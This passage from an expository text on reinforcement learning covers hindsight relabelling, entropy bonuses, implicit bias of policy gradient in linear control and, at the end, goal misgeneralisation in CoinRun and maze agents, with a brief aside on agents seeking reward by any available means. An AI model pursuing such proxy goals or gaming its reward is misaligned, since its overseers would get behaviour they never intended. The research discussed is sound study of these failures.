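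*RELACE* (2026) uses a related comparison to work out which actions mattered in a long task carried out by a language model. After the task ends, the method adds the final outcome to the model's context and measures how the probability of each action taken changes. An ideal predictor would give a higher probability to the actions that made the outcome more likely, for the same reason that the ratio above recovers Q.

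### Crediting the action for luck

Random outcomes cause a separate problem, because a relabelled attempt may have reached its goal by luck. If every action has one certain result, an action that reached a state once will always reach it again from the same starting state, so a relabelled one-step attempt is a flawless demonstration.

In the first example, action a missed the goal 720 times. Relabelling records each miss under the state the agent reached instead, so the relabelled records for the original goal contain 180 successes for a and no failures. A method that estimated action values from these records alone would give both actions a value of 1, when the true values are 0.2 and 0.9. Adding the original records, which include the failures, lowers the estimates to 0.33 and 0.95, which are still too high. *GCHR* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) cites several methods designed to correct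 the bias that relabelling can introduce into learned values.

Imitation is less affected in this example, because the number of successes still affects each action's weight. But as Russo explains, successful runs are selected both for good actions and for lucky draws from the environment, and a policy can copy only the actions. The agent that imitates the successful runs reaches the goal only 43% of the time.

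Luck also affects methods that learn from rewards. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives the example of Alice, who plays badly in a team game but wins because her teammate Megan is very strong. A simple learning rule makes all of Alice's actions more likely, including her mistakes. The paper's remedy is to compare the result with the one expected given Megan's skill, so that Alice learns almost nothing from an unsurprising win. Even under the simple rule, though, losses make the same actions less likely, so luck tends to even out over many games. In relabelled data, failures to reach the original goal are missing from that goal's records, so they never offset the lucky successes.

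The bias becomes more serious if "success" means a high return. Suppose one action always earns 5, while a gamble earns 10 with probability 0.3 and nothing otherwise. If we imitate only the attempts that earned at least 8, every example is a gamble. The imitator therefore always gambles, which maximises its chance of passing the threshold but earns only 3 on average, less than the certain 5. Russo warns that such thresholds can make imitation change the policy more, but in a direction that departs from the true objective.

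*Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2022) proves that these methods can fail to find the optimum in a wide class of stochastic environments, even with unlimited data and no approximation error. Researchers had hoped the methods would always find it, because of an earlier proof that one of them optimises a lower bound on goal-reaching performance. A follow-up, *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning* (Štrupl, 2025), gives the first explicit estimates of how their stability depends on the transition probabilities.

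### Asking for the best recorded action

Some later methods use action values again. Zhang and Stadie found that Q-learning on relabelled data did better than imitation, and that simply combining the two did worse than Q-learning alone. Adding imitation helped only when they restricted it to actions that brought the agent closer to the goal according to the learned values.

Lei, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Supervised and Temporal Difference Learning with Q-Conditioned Maximization*, keep the imitation but give the policy an action value as an extra input. Their method has three parts:

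- A generative model, trained on the recordings, estimates how likely each recorded action was to lead to the goal.
- The policy learns to predict the recorded action from the state, the goal and this estimate, while a second output learns the highest estimate available for that state and goal.
- When the agent acts, it predicts the highest value and asks the policy for the action that goes with it.

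To learn the highest value, Lei and colleagues use *expectile regression*, which penalises predictions that are too low more heavily than predictions that are too high. A setting m, between 0 and 1, controls the imbalance. In the example with actions a and b, the recorded values are 0.2 in 90% of cases and 0.9 in the rest. With m = 0.5 the prediction is their average, 0.27. It rises to 0.55 at m = 0.9 and 0.84 at m = 0.99, and they prove that it approaches the maximum as m approaches 1. All the examples with a value of 0.9 used action b, so a policy given that value as its target picks b every time, whereas plain imitation picks it one time in three.

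They designed the method for *stitching*, or joining parts of different recordings into a route that no single recording contains. Suppose one recording goes from the start through a junction to a dead end, and another goes from elsewhere through the same junction to the goal. No recording goes from the start to the goal, so plain imitation has no example to copy. A model of future states can still predict that the goal is reachable through the junction, because half of the recorded visits there led to it.

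Lei and colleagues tested a version of the method that replaces goal states with returns, using six datasets of a simulated four-legged robot in mazes. The table shows the total score over all six datasets and the score on one of the two largest mazes. The first two methods in the table learn by imitation, while the last learns action values by repeatedly updating each estimate from the estimates for later steps.

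| Method | Total score | Large maze |
|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer | 126.3 | 0.0 |
| Reinformer | 174.8 | 0.4 |
| Q-conditioned maximisation | 316.4 | 38.2 |
| Implicit Q-learning | 432.0 | 53.5 |

The new method closes much of the gap, mostly on the medium and large mazes, where the other imitation methods almost always fail. These scores are the best reached in each experiment rather than the final ones, and Lei and colleagues took the other methods' scores from an earlier paper.

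The theorem does not guarantee optimality, because it covers only recorded actions, whose values depend on what the recorded agent did afterwards. An excellent action may have a low value because that agent acted badly after it. Moving m closer to 1 also sometimes lowered performance. Lei and colleagues suggest that the cause could be overfitting to excessively large values in the data. If so, luck may again be a problem in a different form, because the highest of several noisy estimates is often too high by chance.

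### Exploring before the first arrival

All these methods need data in which the agent gets somewhere near the goal, but single-goal contrastive reinforcement learning starts without any. The agent pursues one difficult goal from the beginning, with no rewards, demonstrations or intermediate targets, and it learned several robot-arm skills before it had ever succeeded. Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025) investigate how this happens in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*.

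The method also learns from states reached later in the same run, but it doesn't imitate. A critic learns one vector for each state-action pair and one for each possible future state. Training increases the match between a pair's vector and the vectors of states that followed it, and reduces the match with vectors of states from elsewhere in the data. The actor then favours actions whose vectors match the goal's vector. Before the goal is first reached, the critic has no data on what leads to it, so it isn't obvious why this should produce useful behaviour.

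Bastankhah and colleagues assume that training makes each action's vector equal to the average vector of the states that follow it. Under this assumption, they prove that the actor maximises an ordinary discounted return. The reward for each state is the similarity between its vector and the goal's. Nobody designed this reward, and it changes as the vectors change.

At first, all states have similar vectors, so every state looks like the goal. As the agent explores, the critic has to tell the visited states apart. The part their vectors share doesn't help with this, and because every vector has a fixed length, training gradually removes it, including the resemblance to the goal. Bastankhah and colleagues prove, for a simplified starting point and a fixed goal vector, that the visited states' similarity to the goal falls to zero. Those states stop attracting the agent, so it moves on to places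 it hasn't tried.

Once the agent reaches the goal, the effect reverses. The goal is now among the states that followed the agent's actions, so training pulls the vectors along the successful route towards the goal's vector. The agent then follows that route again. Bastankhah and colleagues observed this second phase in experiments but have not proved that it always happens.

To test whether neural networks were responsible, they built a version without any, which stored a vector of 16 numbers for each state in a table. They tried it on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs. As the theory predicts, the states the agent visited most became less similar to the goal before the first success and more similar after it.

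Bastankhah and colleagues then replaced the vectors with a separate similarity score for every pair of states, and kept the same training rule. The agent needed about 100 times as many samples to find the goal, and its success rate stayed low. With vectors, all the similarities come from a few numbers per state, which makes the representation *low-rank*. Changing one state's vector therefore changes its similarity to every other state, which doesn't happen when each pair has its own score. They conclude that the exploration comes from training low-rank representations with this rule, and that neither the networks nor the training rule alone explains it. Networks still help in continuous spaces, because ruling out one state also makes nearby states less attractive.

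How the agent collects data also matters. When it pursued goals drawn at random from the whole maze, frequently visited states continued to resemble the main goal, and exploration failed. Given a goal that doesn't exist, the agent searched the entire maze and eventually wandered at random.

This implicit reward can conflict with taking the shortest route. It rewards the agent for being in a state that resembles the goal, much like the repeated bonus for entering cell 2, and lacks the matching penalty for leaving that makes potential-based shaping safe. Bastankhah and colleagues tested its influence by assigning the goal's vector to a patch of states in one room of a four-room maze. The agent visited the patch far more often, and frequently detoured through it even when it went on to reach the real goal. In another test, they moved the agent's starting point closer to the goal during training.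 The agent headed for the nearest region that resembled the goal, even when a shorter path led straight to the goal.

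## Linear control trained from a few starting states

When training in the corridor always starts from cell 3, four policies tie for the best return, and the reward doesn't determine which of them the agent learns. In some control problems, we can work out which policy the agent learns because the system is linear, the controller is a matrix and training is ordinary gradient descent. We can then follow each update and see which parts of the controller it leaves unchanged.

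The *linear quadratic regulator* (LQR) is a standard problem in control engineering. The state x is a list of numbers, such as a position and a velocity, and the controller responds with another list of numbers, u. The next state is

Ax + Bu

where the matrix A describes how the system moves by itself and B describes the effect of the control. The target is the zero state. The cost of each step is again the squared distance from the target, usually with a charge for large controls added. The controller is also linear, u = Kx, so learning means choosing the entries of the matrix K. Because engineers minimise cost instead of maximising reward, regret here means the extra cost above the lowest achievable. The problems below have no discounting and stop after a fixed number of steps H, called the horizon.

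*Policy gradient* calculates how the training cost would change with each entry of K, then adjusts every entry slightly to lower the cost. Razin, Alexander and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Bias of Policy Gradient in Linear Quadratic Control*, studied which K this produces when training covers too few starting states to determine K. They removed the penalty on large controls and assumed the controller can push the state in any direction. The best controller then brings the state to zero in a single step, so the optimal path is again the shortest one.

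### Two systems, one starting state

Suppose the state has two coordinates, B is the identity matrix (the control adds to the state), and training always starts from (1, 0). The first column of K is the control at (1, 0), and the second is the control at (0, 1). The control at any other state is a weighted sum of the two. A controller is optimal in training if it takes (1, 0) to zero in one step. That fixes the first column and leaves the second free, so infinitely many controllers are optimal in training.

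Let K start at zero and each training run last two steps. The training cost is 1 for the starting state plus the squared lengths of the next two states.

If A is also the identity, a state stays where it is unless the controller moves it. The first training run is therefore (1, 0), (1, 0), (1, 0). The entries in K's second column are multiplied by the state's second coordinate, which is zero throughout the run, so they don't affect the cost and receive no gradient. The update changes only K's top-left entry, so the second coordinate stays zero in later runs too, and K's second column stays at zero however long training lasts. The final controller takes (1, 0) to zero in one step. From (0, 1) it applies no control, and the state never moves.

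Now suppose A swaps the two coordinates. With K at zero, the first training run is (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0), so it passes through the state that training never starts from. Write c for the share of the first swap that the controller leaves in place, so that (1, 0) goes to (0, c), and b for the share left when (0, 1) goes to (b, 0). Both start at 1, and the training cost is

1 + c² + c²b²

The derivatives at the start are 4 for c and 2 for b. The control at (1, 0) affects the cost of both later states, while the control at (0, 1) affects only the last one, so its derivative is half as large. With a step size of 1/4, one update takes c to 0 and b to 1/2. The training cost is now at its minimum, so learning stops with the second column half learned.

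| Starting from (0, 1) | A is the identity | A swaps the coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Next two states | (0, 1), (0, 1) | (0.5, 0), (0, 0) |
| Cost of the trained controller | 3 | 1.25 |
| Cost with no control at (0, 1) | 3 | 2 |
| Lowest possible cost | 1 | 1 |

Both trained controllers have zero regret from (1, 0). From (0, 1), one never reaches the target, while the other reaches it in two steps instead of one, with a regret of 0.25. They do worse from (0, 1) because they stopped learning once their only training route was perfect. Neither heads for a wrong target, as game-playing agents sometimes do in new levels.

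The result also depends on the step size. With very small steps, b ends at about 0.75 instead of 0.5, because it has moved less by the time c reaches zero. The cost from (0, 1) is then about 1.57.

### States that training passes through

Razin and colleagues generalise the identity example by proving that if K starts at zero, the control stays zero at any state at right angles to every state visited in training. This is because each row of the gradient is a combination of visited states, and so each row of K is too. When the system never leaves the directions covered by the training starts, the trained controller does no better in the remaining directions than one that applies no control there. If A and B are both the identity, this happens for every choice of training starts that leaves some direction uncovered, and the regret from starting in an uncovered direction equals the horizon.

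Their second result generalises the swap. The system passes the state round all D coordinates in turn, training starts from the first coordinate, and the horizon is a multiple of D. For a particular step size, policy gradient reaches the lowest training cost after one update. Its average regret from the other coordinates is at most

4(D − 1)² / (H + D)²

times that of the controller that applies no control there. With D = 2 and H = 2 this is 0.25, which matches the table exactly. It falls to 0.11 for H = 4 and 0.04 for H = 8, and approaches zero as the horizon grows, because longer runs pass through the untrained coordinates more often.

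With five coordinates and five steps, the update leaves 20% of the original movement at the second coordinate, 40% at the third, 60% at the fourth and 80% at the fifth. Controls late in the run affect few later costs, so training improves them least.

Most real systems are neither as inert as the identity nor as convenient as a perfect rotation. For their third result, Razin and colleagues therefore drew the entries of A at random from a normal distribution. A run of D steps in such a system almost surely covers every direction. They prove that, for a small enough step size η, a single update already reduces the average error in the untrained directions by at least a fraction

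ηH(H − 1) / D

The error here is the squared length of the state after one step from an untrained direction, compared with applying no control there.

However, the guaranteed improvement is tiny. The largest step size the theorem allows shrinks faster than exponentially as the horizon grows. With two coordinates and a horizon of two steps, the guaranteed reduction is at most 0.06%, and with five of each it is about 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹. A second version of the theorem holds for most individual systems instead of on average, but it requires more than 12,000 coordinates for a horizon of two steps and 90% confidence. Both versions cover only the first update. They establish the direction of the effect, but its size has to be measured in experiments.

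Razin and colleagues trained controllers on systems with five coordinates and five steps, running each kind of system 20 times with 100,000 updates per run. The median training cost came within 10⁻⁸ of the minimum for every kind of system. When A was the identity, the controllers did no better from untrained directions than the theory allows. They did much better in the rotating and random systems, though not perfectly. Results were often worse in random systems than in the rotating one, which the theory doesn't explain. Extending the horizon from five steps to eight improved the results, but Razin and colleagues could not train the controllers consistently with much longer horizons.

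### Changing the cost changes the tie

The choice of cost function affects which controllers tie on training cost and which one training produces. In the swap example, suppose the cost includes only the first coordinate. The training cost becomes 1 + c²b², and c and b now have equal derivatives. With a step size of 1/2, one update takes both to zero, which makes the controller perfect from every state. Training on the full cost, which includes both coordinates, improves the controller less at (0, 1), because more of the credit goes to the earlier control. Razin and colleagues prove more generally that, in the rotating system, a cost on the first coordinate alone gives perfect results at a finite horizon, as measured by that cost.

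Penalising large controls can remove the tie between controllers. If the penalty equals the squared length of the control and the horizon is infinite, the best controller in the rotating system cancels about 62% of the movement on each step. The state therefore shrinks without ever reaching zero and keeps passing through all the coordinates. A controller must act correctly at each of them to be optimal, so only one controller is optimal from the training start, and it is also optimal from every other start. The penalty doesn't remove the tie when A is the identity, because the state then shrinks along one line and never visits the other directions.

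The simplest remedy in that case is to train from (0, 1) as well. In the rotating system, training from one starting state gives some of the benefit of training from several. Razin and colleagues hope that engineers will find ways to choose starting states for training by how much of the state space the system passes through from them, but they don't offer a method for doing so.

### The smallest matrix is the wrong guess

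In the swap example, policy gradient with a step size of 1/4 finds a K with a larger Euclidean norm (the square root of the sum of the squared entries) than it needs to be optimal in training. The smallest K that is optimal in training has a zero second column and a squared norm of 1. The K found by policy gradient has a squared norm of 1.25, and the extra 0.25 comes from the useful control at (0, 1). Someone who knows the theory of ordinary prediction problems might expect the smallest K, because gradient descent from zero finds the solution with the smallest norm when a linear predictor has more parameters than its data can determine.

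A controller's outputs determine which states it visits next, so training it on one starting state can give it data about others. By contrast, a predictor's training inputs don't depend on its predictions. Razin and colleagues leave open whether policy gradient minimises some other measure of complexity.

Minimum-norm solutions do appear elsewhere in linear control. *Data-Driven Continuous-Time LQR* (2026) studies a method that describes the controller using recorded data and another matrix, G. With noise-free data and a suitable starting point, a continuous version of gradient descent reaches the smallest G that gives the optimal controller, without any penalty on its size. This bias selects one way of writing the optimal controller, so it adds no regret. In the swap example, by contrast, a preference for the smallest K would have raised the cost of starting at (0, 1) from 1.25 to 2.

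### A pendulum and a quadcopter

Razin and colleagues also trained neural networks to control two simulated nonlinear systems. In the pendulum problem, the controller applies a torque to bring the pendulum upright and keep it there. The pendulum hangs straight down at an angle of 0 and is upright at 3.14 radians. Training used two starting angles, 2.64 and 3.64 radians, each about 29 degrees from upright.

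| Starting angle not used in training | Final angle, ordinary training | Final angle, comparison controller |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 3.10 | 0.00 |
| 0.79 | 3.10 | 0.01 |
| 1.57 | 3.11 | 0.02 |
| 4.71 | 3.17 | 6.27 |
| 5.50 | 3.18 | 6.28 |

The comparison controller had a second training objective, which rewarded it for bringing the pendulum to the hanging position from the unseen starts. (An angle of 6.28 radians is a full turn, so it also means hanging down.) It still balanced the pendulum from both training angles. Good performance in training therefore didn't guarantee that the ordinary controller would succeed from other starts. It succeeded there because of how training selected among the possible solutions.

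An untrained network usually outputs values near zero, so the pendulum falls in the early training runs and passes through the lower angles. This is the same kind of accidental exploration as in the swap example.

The quadcopter, a small aircraft with four rotors, had to hover at a height of 1. Razin and colleagues trained its controller from seven positions at heights between 0.75 and 1.25, then tested it from five positions at height 0.5. After 50 steps, the quadcopter's heights in the five tests were 1.00, 1.02, 1.04, 0.88 and 0.50, and in the last test it was tilted and falling fast. They call the results for both systems near-perfect, but that description fits the pendulum better than the quadcopter. The comparison controller, whose added objective had a target height of 0, ended close to that height in all five tests.

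Results got worse further from the training positions. In another experiment, the quadcopter was falling at the end of all five extra tests from height 0.25, even when its height was close to 1.

A third experiment fits the theory less well. The quadcopter trained from positions up to 0.5 to the side of the target, and in the most distant test it started 1.25 to the side. It finished within 0.13 of the target position, although it was still tilted and moving. A quadcopter without control falls straight down, so early training runs don't drift sideways into the test positions. Razin and colleagues conclude that non-linear systems need a better measure of exploration than a list of the places visited. A neural network also uses the same weights in every state, so an update made at one position changes its output at others, while in the linear examples the controller's response stays unchanged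 in any direction that training never visits.

Razin and colleagues ran small experiments, training five networks for each set-up and showing the one with the median result. They note that reinforcement-learning systems often do poorly in practice from unfamiliar starting states. The theory offers one possible reason, since it predicts failure when the controlled system doesn't take training runs into the states that matter.

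### From matrices to networks

Later work has looked at what changes when a network replaces the matrix K, even if the network can only compute linear functions. Suppose a controller for a single number multiplies the state by k₁ and then by k₂, so its overall gain is k₁k₂. For small steps, gradient descent changes this gain by

−η × (k₁² + k₂²) × (slope of the cost with respect to the gain)

The factors 1 and −1 give a gain of −1, and so do 10 and −0.1. The two controllers behave identically, but the same training step changes the second controller's gain about 50 times as much.

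*Some remarks on gradient dominance and LQR policy optimization* (2025) analyses chains of linear layers like this one and reports that the search for the optimal controller converges faster, in a certain sense, than with a single matrix. *Training Dynamics and Induced Preconditioning of ReLU Policy Gradient for Scalar LQR* (2026) studies networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs. The update to the controller again depends on the individual weights as well as on what the controller does. The paper also notes that earlier convergence results did not directly establish whether ordinary finite steps keep such a controller stable and bring it to the optimum. Both papers study how training reaches the optimal controller, while Razin and colleagues study which controller training produces when several are optimal for the starting states used in training.

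The starting weights can also cause exploration. In the identity example, suppose the bottom-left entry of K starts at 0.1 instead of zero. The first run then goes from (1, 0) to (1, 0.1), and the second column receives a small gradient. *Exploration Behavior of Untrained Policies* (2025) proposes that a network's architecture and starting weights determine how an untrained policy explores, and supports this with some initial theory and experiments. The untrained policy collects the first training data, so even before reward has any influence, the policy's quirks can affect what the agent learns.

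### Keeping several actions likely

In the swap example, a bias determines which controller training produces when several tie in training but differ elsewhere. Actor-critic training has a weaker bias, which Hu and colleagues proved, towards dividing probability evenly among the optimal actions. Such a policy has high *entropy*, a measure of how evenly probability is spread. Entropy is zero if one action is certain, and ln 2, or about 0.69, if two actions are equally likely.

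The method's actor keeps a score for each action. After each round, it adds the critic's estimate of the action's value, multiplied by a step size, to that score. It then chooses each action with probability proportional to e raised to the action's score. Suppose three actions have values of 1, 1 and 0, and all scores start at zero. With exact estimates and a step size of 1, the probabilities after five rounds are 49.8%, 49.8% and 0.3%. The two optimal actions always receive the same increase, so their probabilities stay equal, while the third action's probability keeps falling.

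Errors in real estimates could gradually push the policy towards one of the optimal actions. Hu and colleagues show that this drift stays limited. Accurate estimates keep the policy close to the even one, and such a policy keeps visiting enough of the environment for the critic's estimates to remain accurate. They prove this for an agent that learns from one unbroken run, without restarts that could help it recover if its policy stopped exploring.

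The proof guarantees a regret of ε only after a run of length about 1/ε¹⁶, ignoring constants and logarithms. An earlier analysis needed 1/ε⁶, but it assumed that every policy explores well, and it forced the agent to try random actions. The weakness of the pull can also matter a lot in long tasks. Suppose a goal requires 20 correct actions in a row. A reference policy that takes each one with probability 0.95 reaches the goal about 36% of the time, while a nearby policy that takes each correct action half as often reaches it less than once in a million attempts. Hu and colleagues leave open when this implicit exploration is better than an explicit method.

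### Paying for entropy

Engineers often encourage exploration more directly by adding an entropy bonus to the reward. The size of the bonus is set by a number called the *temperature*, written λ. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, set out the standard result: under the best policy for the combined objective, the probability of an action is proportional to

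exp(action value / λ)

where the action value includes any later bonuses. Every action therefore has a positive probability. If some action lies outside the optimal set, the policy takes it some of the time, so it has positive regret under the original reward wherever that state comes up.

In the corridor, the direct route is worth 0.729 and the detour 0.590. In a single choice between them at a temperature of 0.1, the agent is exp(1.39), or about 4, times as likely to take the direct route as the detour, so it takes the detour 20% of the time.

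| Temperature | Probability of the worse option | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 0.064 |
| 0.1 | 20% | 0.028 |
| 0.05 | 6% | 0.008 |
| 0.01 | about one in a million | almost zero |

This is the intended optimum of the new objective, so further training won't remove it. At a temperature of 0.1, the agent loses 0.028 in expected return but gains an entropy bonus of 0.050.

With a step size of 1 and exact values, the actor-critic method without a bonus reaches the same policy after ten rounds, taking the worse option 20% of the time. The explicit bonus holds the policy there. Without it, the gap between the scores keeps growing, and after 50 rounds the method takes the worse option only 0.1% of the time.

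The effect is larger when the agent can collect the bonus on every step. In the full corridor with γ = 0.9 and a temperature of 0.1, the best policy for the combined objective steps left 18% of the time in cell 4 and 43% of the time in cell 1. It still reaches the goal with probability 1, but takes about 7.6 steps on average instead of 4, partly because the agent stops collecting bonuses once it arrives.

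### When the bonus favours failure

In the corridor, right remains the most likely action in every cell, so an agent that always takes its most likely action after training would follow the shortest path. *High entropy leads to symmetry-equivariant policies in Dec-POMDPs* (2025) makes the same switch to the most likely actions after training, in cooperative games where each player sees only part of the situation. Training with a very large bonus can produce an almost random policy with a low return, and switching to its most likely actions afterwards may raise the return considerably.

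The switch doesn't help if the bonus has made the agent prefer the wrong action. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) gives an example with two decisions, each a number between −1 and 1. A negative first number leads to a good state, and any other number leads to a bad one. In the good state, the agent earns 1 if its second number is between −0.1 and 0.1, and −20 otherwise. In the bad state, it always earns −1.

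Spreading probability evenly over an interval of width w gives an entropy of ln w. To succeed in the good state, the agent has to stay within a width of 0.2, which has an entropy of −1.61. In the bad state nothing it does matters, so it can use the whole width of 2, with an entropy of 0.69. At a temperature of 1, ignoring the slight discounting, the totals are

- good state: 1 − 1.61 = −0.61
- bad state: −1 + 0.69 = −0.31

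The bad state now has the higher total, and the best policy for the combined objective goes there nearly 60% of the time. Below a temperature of about 0.87, the good state's total is higher again.

Zhang and colleagues trained agents on this problem with two widely used algorithms. Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), whose objective includes an entropy bonus, settled on the half of the range that leads to the bad state. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), run without that objective, learned the correct choice. Zhang and colleagues also prove that adding states of this kind to a problem with continuous actions can make the best policy under the bonus arbitrarily bad at a chosen state without changing the true optimal policy. The theorem shows how badly a bonus can mislead in a problem built for the purpose, not how often this happens in ordinary problems.

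Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern in a simulated quadcopter that had to follow a path. SAC learned quickly with a simplified model of flight but always failed with a realistic one, where PPO could succeed from the same starting conditions. In tasks like this, the agent has to act precisely at a series of critical moments. A mistake leads to states where every action is about equally poor, so the agent can earn a high entropy bonus there by acting randomly. Zhang and colleagues don't reject the entropy bonus in general, since SAC does well on many standard tasks that benefit from exploration and robustness.

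An engineer can also reduce the bonus gradually during training. Cao and colleagues note that the policy approaches a true optimum as the temperature goes to zero. In *Convergence Theorems for Entropy-Regularized and Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Jhaveri, Wiltzer and colleagues (2025) present a version with separately controlled temperatures that guarantees convergence to one particular optimal policy. In one form of the method, this policy chooses uniformly among the optimal actions, as Hu and colleagues' reference policy does.

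## Which goal a trained agent pursues in new levels

The linear controllers did badly from new starting states because training had never taught them what to do there. A game-playing agent can fail in a new level even though it keeps all its skill, because it uses that skill to go somewhere other than the goal.

Lauro Langosco and colleagues were the first to demonstrate such goal misgeneralisation experimentally, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts on the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent receives a reward of 10 for touching the coin, which ends the level, and no reward for anything else. A program generates the levels, so an agent can't succeed by memorising a few of them. Throughout training, the coin was at the right-hand end of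 the level, next to a wall.

In the training levels, running right reliably led to the coin. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin to a random reachable place in new levels, the agent still dodged the enemies and jumped the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. The reward was written correctly and hadn't changed, so running past the coin was not an optimal action.

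Langosco and colleagues worked out how often an agent that couldn't see coins would bump into one by chance. The trained agent missed the coin somewhat less often than such an agent would, so the coin had at least a little influence on it.

### An actor and a critic with different targets

The CoinRun agent learned by an actor-critic method, in which a critic estimates how good each situation is. Across 950 images from different stages of the levels, the critic's estimates were much higher near the end of a level, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. The critic seems to have learned to assign high value to the end wall.

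The actor had learned a different target from the critic. In a test with an end wall that the agent could walk through, the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, so an actor with the same target would have stopped there or come back. The agent kept going right, through the wall, all 114 times it reached it.

The agent could not get past the wall in training, so "go right" and "go to the wall" produced the same behaviour. The critic shapes the actor during training but doesn't choose actions afterwards. Langosco and colleagues point out that an actor could misgeneralise in this way even if the critic had learned the true values.

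One definition of goal misgeneralisation distinguishes a wrong goal from a loss of skill by comparing two explanations of the agent's path. One is that the agent was heading for some target, with occasional random moves. The other is that it was following a simple fixed rule, such as turning left whenever a wall is ahead. If the first explanation makes the path more likely and the agent still earns little reward, the behaviour counts as goal misgeneralisation.

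On constructed paths in a 20-by-20 grid, the calculation gave a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed to a path that led to the goal's former location, and 0.07 to one that wandered at random until it met a memorised route. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, so in CoinRun the attributed goal is a hypothesis supported by tests like the one with the permeable wall.

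### Goals that fit the same rewards

Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár (2023) call the set of goals consistent with the rewards given in training the *training-compatible goal set*. Their analysis assumes that a trained agent learns some goal from this set.

CoinRun shows how large the set can be. Suppose a goal is worth w points for touching the coin and 10 − w for reaching the end of the level. In training, both always happen together, so the total is 10 whatever w is. If the coin is halfway along, the agent has to choose, because touching the coin ends the level. With w above 5 it should take the coin, and with w below 5 it should run on to the end. The training rewards fit both choices equally well. (The set may also include getting the reward by any available means, which matters more for language-model agents.)

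One level with the coin elsewhere is enough, in principle, to rule out every value of w except 10. A learning method doesn't rule out wrong goals so strictly, because it responds to how much reward the agent loses by pursuing them. If 2% of the training levels have a randomly placed coin, an agent that always runs to the end loses at most 0.2 of the available 10 points per level on average. Langosco and colleagues found that even this share greatly reduced goal misgeneralisation in CoinRun, and that larger shares reduced it further.

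When several goals fit the training reward equally well, the reward doesn't determine which one an agent will learn. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to favour goals that are easier to detect than the intended one, or that the agent achieves more often during training. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went for the gem 89% of the time in 102 mazes, so it followed colour more often than shape.

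In another maze, an agent collected keys and used them to open chests, and only opening chests earned reward. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful, but test levels had twice as many keys as chests. In the test, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory display. An agent that opens every chest after such a detour still completes the task, but it has positive regret because the reward comes later than it could.

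Key collecting resembles the problem with rewarding an agent for useful intermediate steps, except that this agent received no reward for collecting keys.

### A mouse with more than one target

Langosco and colleagues also trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in a maze. When the cheese was always in the top-right corner during training, the mouse went to that corner in new mazes and ignored the cheese. They trained other networks with the cheese placed randomly within a larger region around the corner.

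Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied the network trained with cheese anywhere in the top-right 5-by-5 region. They tested it on 5,239 mazes where the cheese was outside that region and the mouse had to choose at some square between the path to the cheese and the path to the corner. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. In the rest it usually went towards the corner, though sometimes it ended up at neither place.

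Three measurements of the maze predicted whether the mouse would reach the cheese with 82.4% accuracy:

- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner;
- the number of steps from the fork to the cheese;
- the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese.

The mouse was less likely to reach the cheese when any of these was larger. The distance from the cheese to the corner mattered most, since accuracy fell to 75.9% without it. An earlier post by Turner, Mini and colleagues (2023), also called *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, shows the mouse taking a four-square detour for cheese near the corner in one maze, but not a two-square detour for cheese further from the corner in another.

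The third measurement's influence is odd. The mazes have no loops, so there is only one direct path to the cheese, and an agent that discounts later rewards should care about the number of steps along that path, not the straight-line distance through walls. The effect is small, however. Leaving this measurement out lowers accuracy only to 81.7%, and Mini and colleagues are more cautious about it than about the number of steps.

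Mini and colleagues also found that 11 of the 128 channels (grids of numbers) about halfway through the network respond to the position of the cheese. They replaced the numbers in these 11 channels with those the network produced for another maze, then checked the mouse's most likely move at the fork. The move changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, compared with 11% when it was in the same place. Raising just one of the 32,768 numbers in the 128 channels often drew the mouse to the matching part of the maze, though this worked less well for places far from the route to the corner.

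A commenter on the earlier post asked why such a channel should count as part of the mouse's motivation when it might just record where the cheese is. Turner replied that any motivation has to be made of simple parts like this one. The dispute matters little for predicting behaviour, because changing the channel redirects the mouse under either description.

### Whether the bias overrode the reward

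Alexander Turner, who supervised the maze project, concludes that the network trained with cheese anywhere in a 5-by-5 region learned several goals, each of which becomes stronger in particular circumstances, and that some of them would not maximise reward if the mouse followed them alone. He argues against the view that training first selects the policies with the most reward, with inductive bias only breaking ties. That view fits the network whose cheese was always in the corner square, because going to the corner and going to the cheese earned the same reward. With cheese anywhere in the 5-by-5 region, going to the corner often misses it. If training selected for reward first, Turner argues, it would have produced a mouse that always goes to the cheese.

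"Go to the corner" is outside the training-compatible goal set here, but a mouse trained to maximise reward might still not go to the cheese in every maze. The training rewards cover only mazes with cheese near the corner. A mouse that goes to cheese near the corner, but heads for the corner when the cheese is elsewhere, earns the maximum training reward. It therefore ties with a mouse that always goes to the cheese, like the tied policies in the corridor.

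Whether the reward was overridden therefore depends on how the mouse behaves in mazes like those it trained on. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* (2023) provides some evidence about the same network. It identifies channels near the network's output that act as directions, such as "go up" or "go right", and then examines forks where one of these channels was strongly active.

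When the "right" channel was strongly active and the cheese was in the training region, the mouse's most likely move led towards the cheese in every case counted. In 2% of cases that move was not to the right, even though the corner lay that way. With the cheese outside the training region, the mouse still went right 98% of the time, but only about a third of its moves led towards the cheese. Results for the "up" channel were almost identical.

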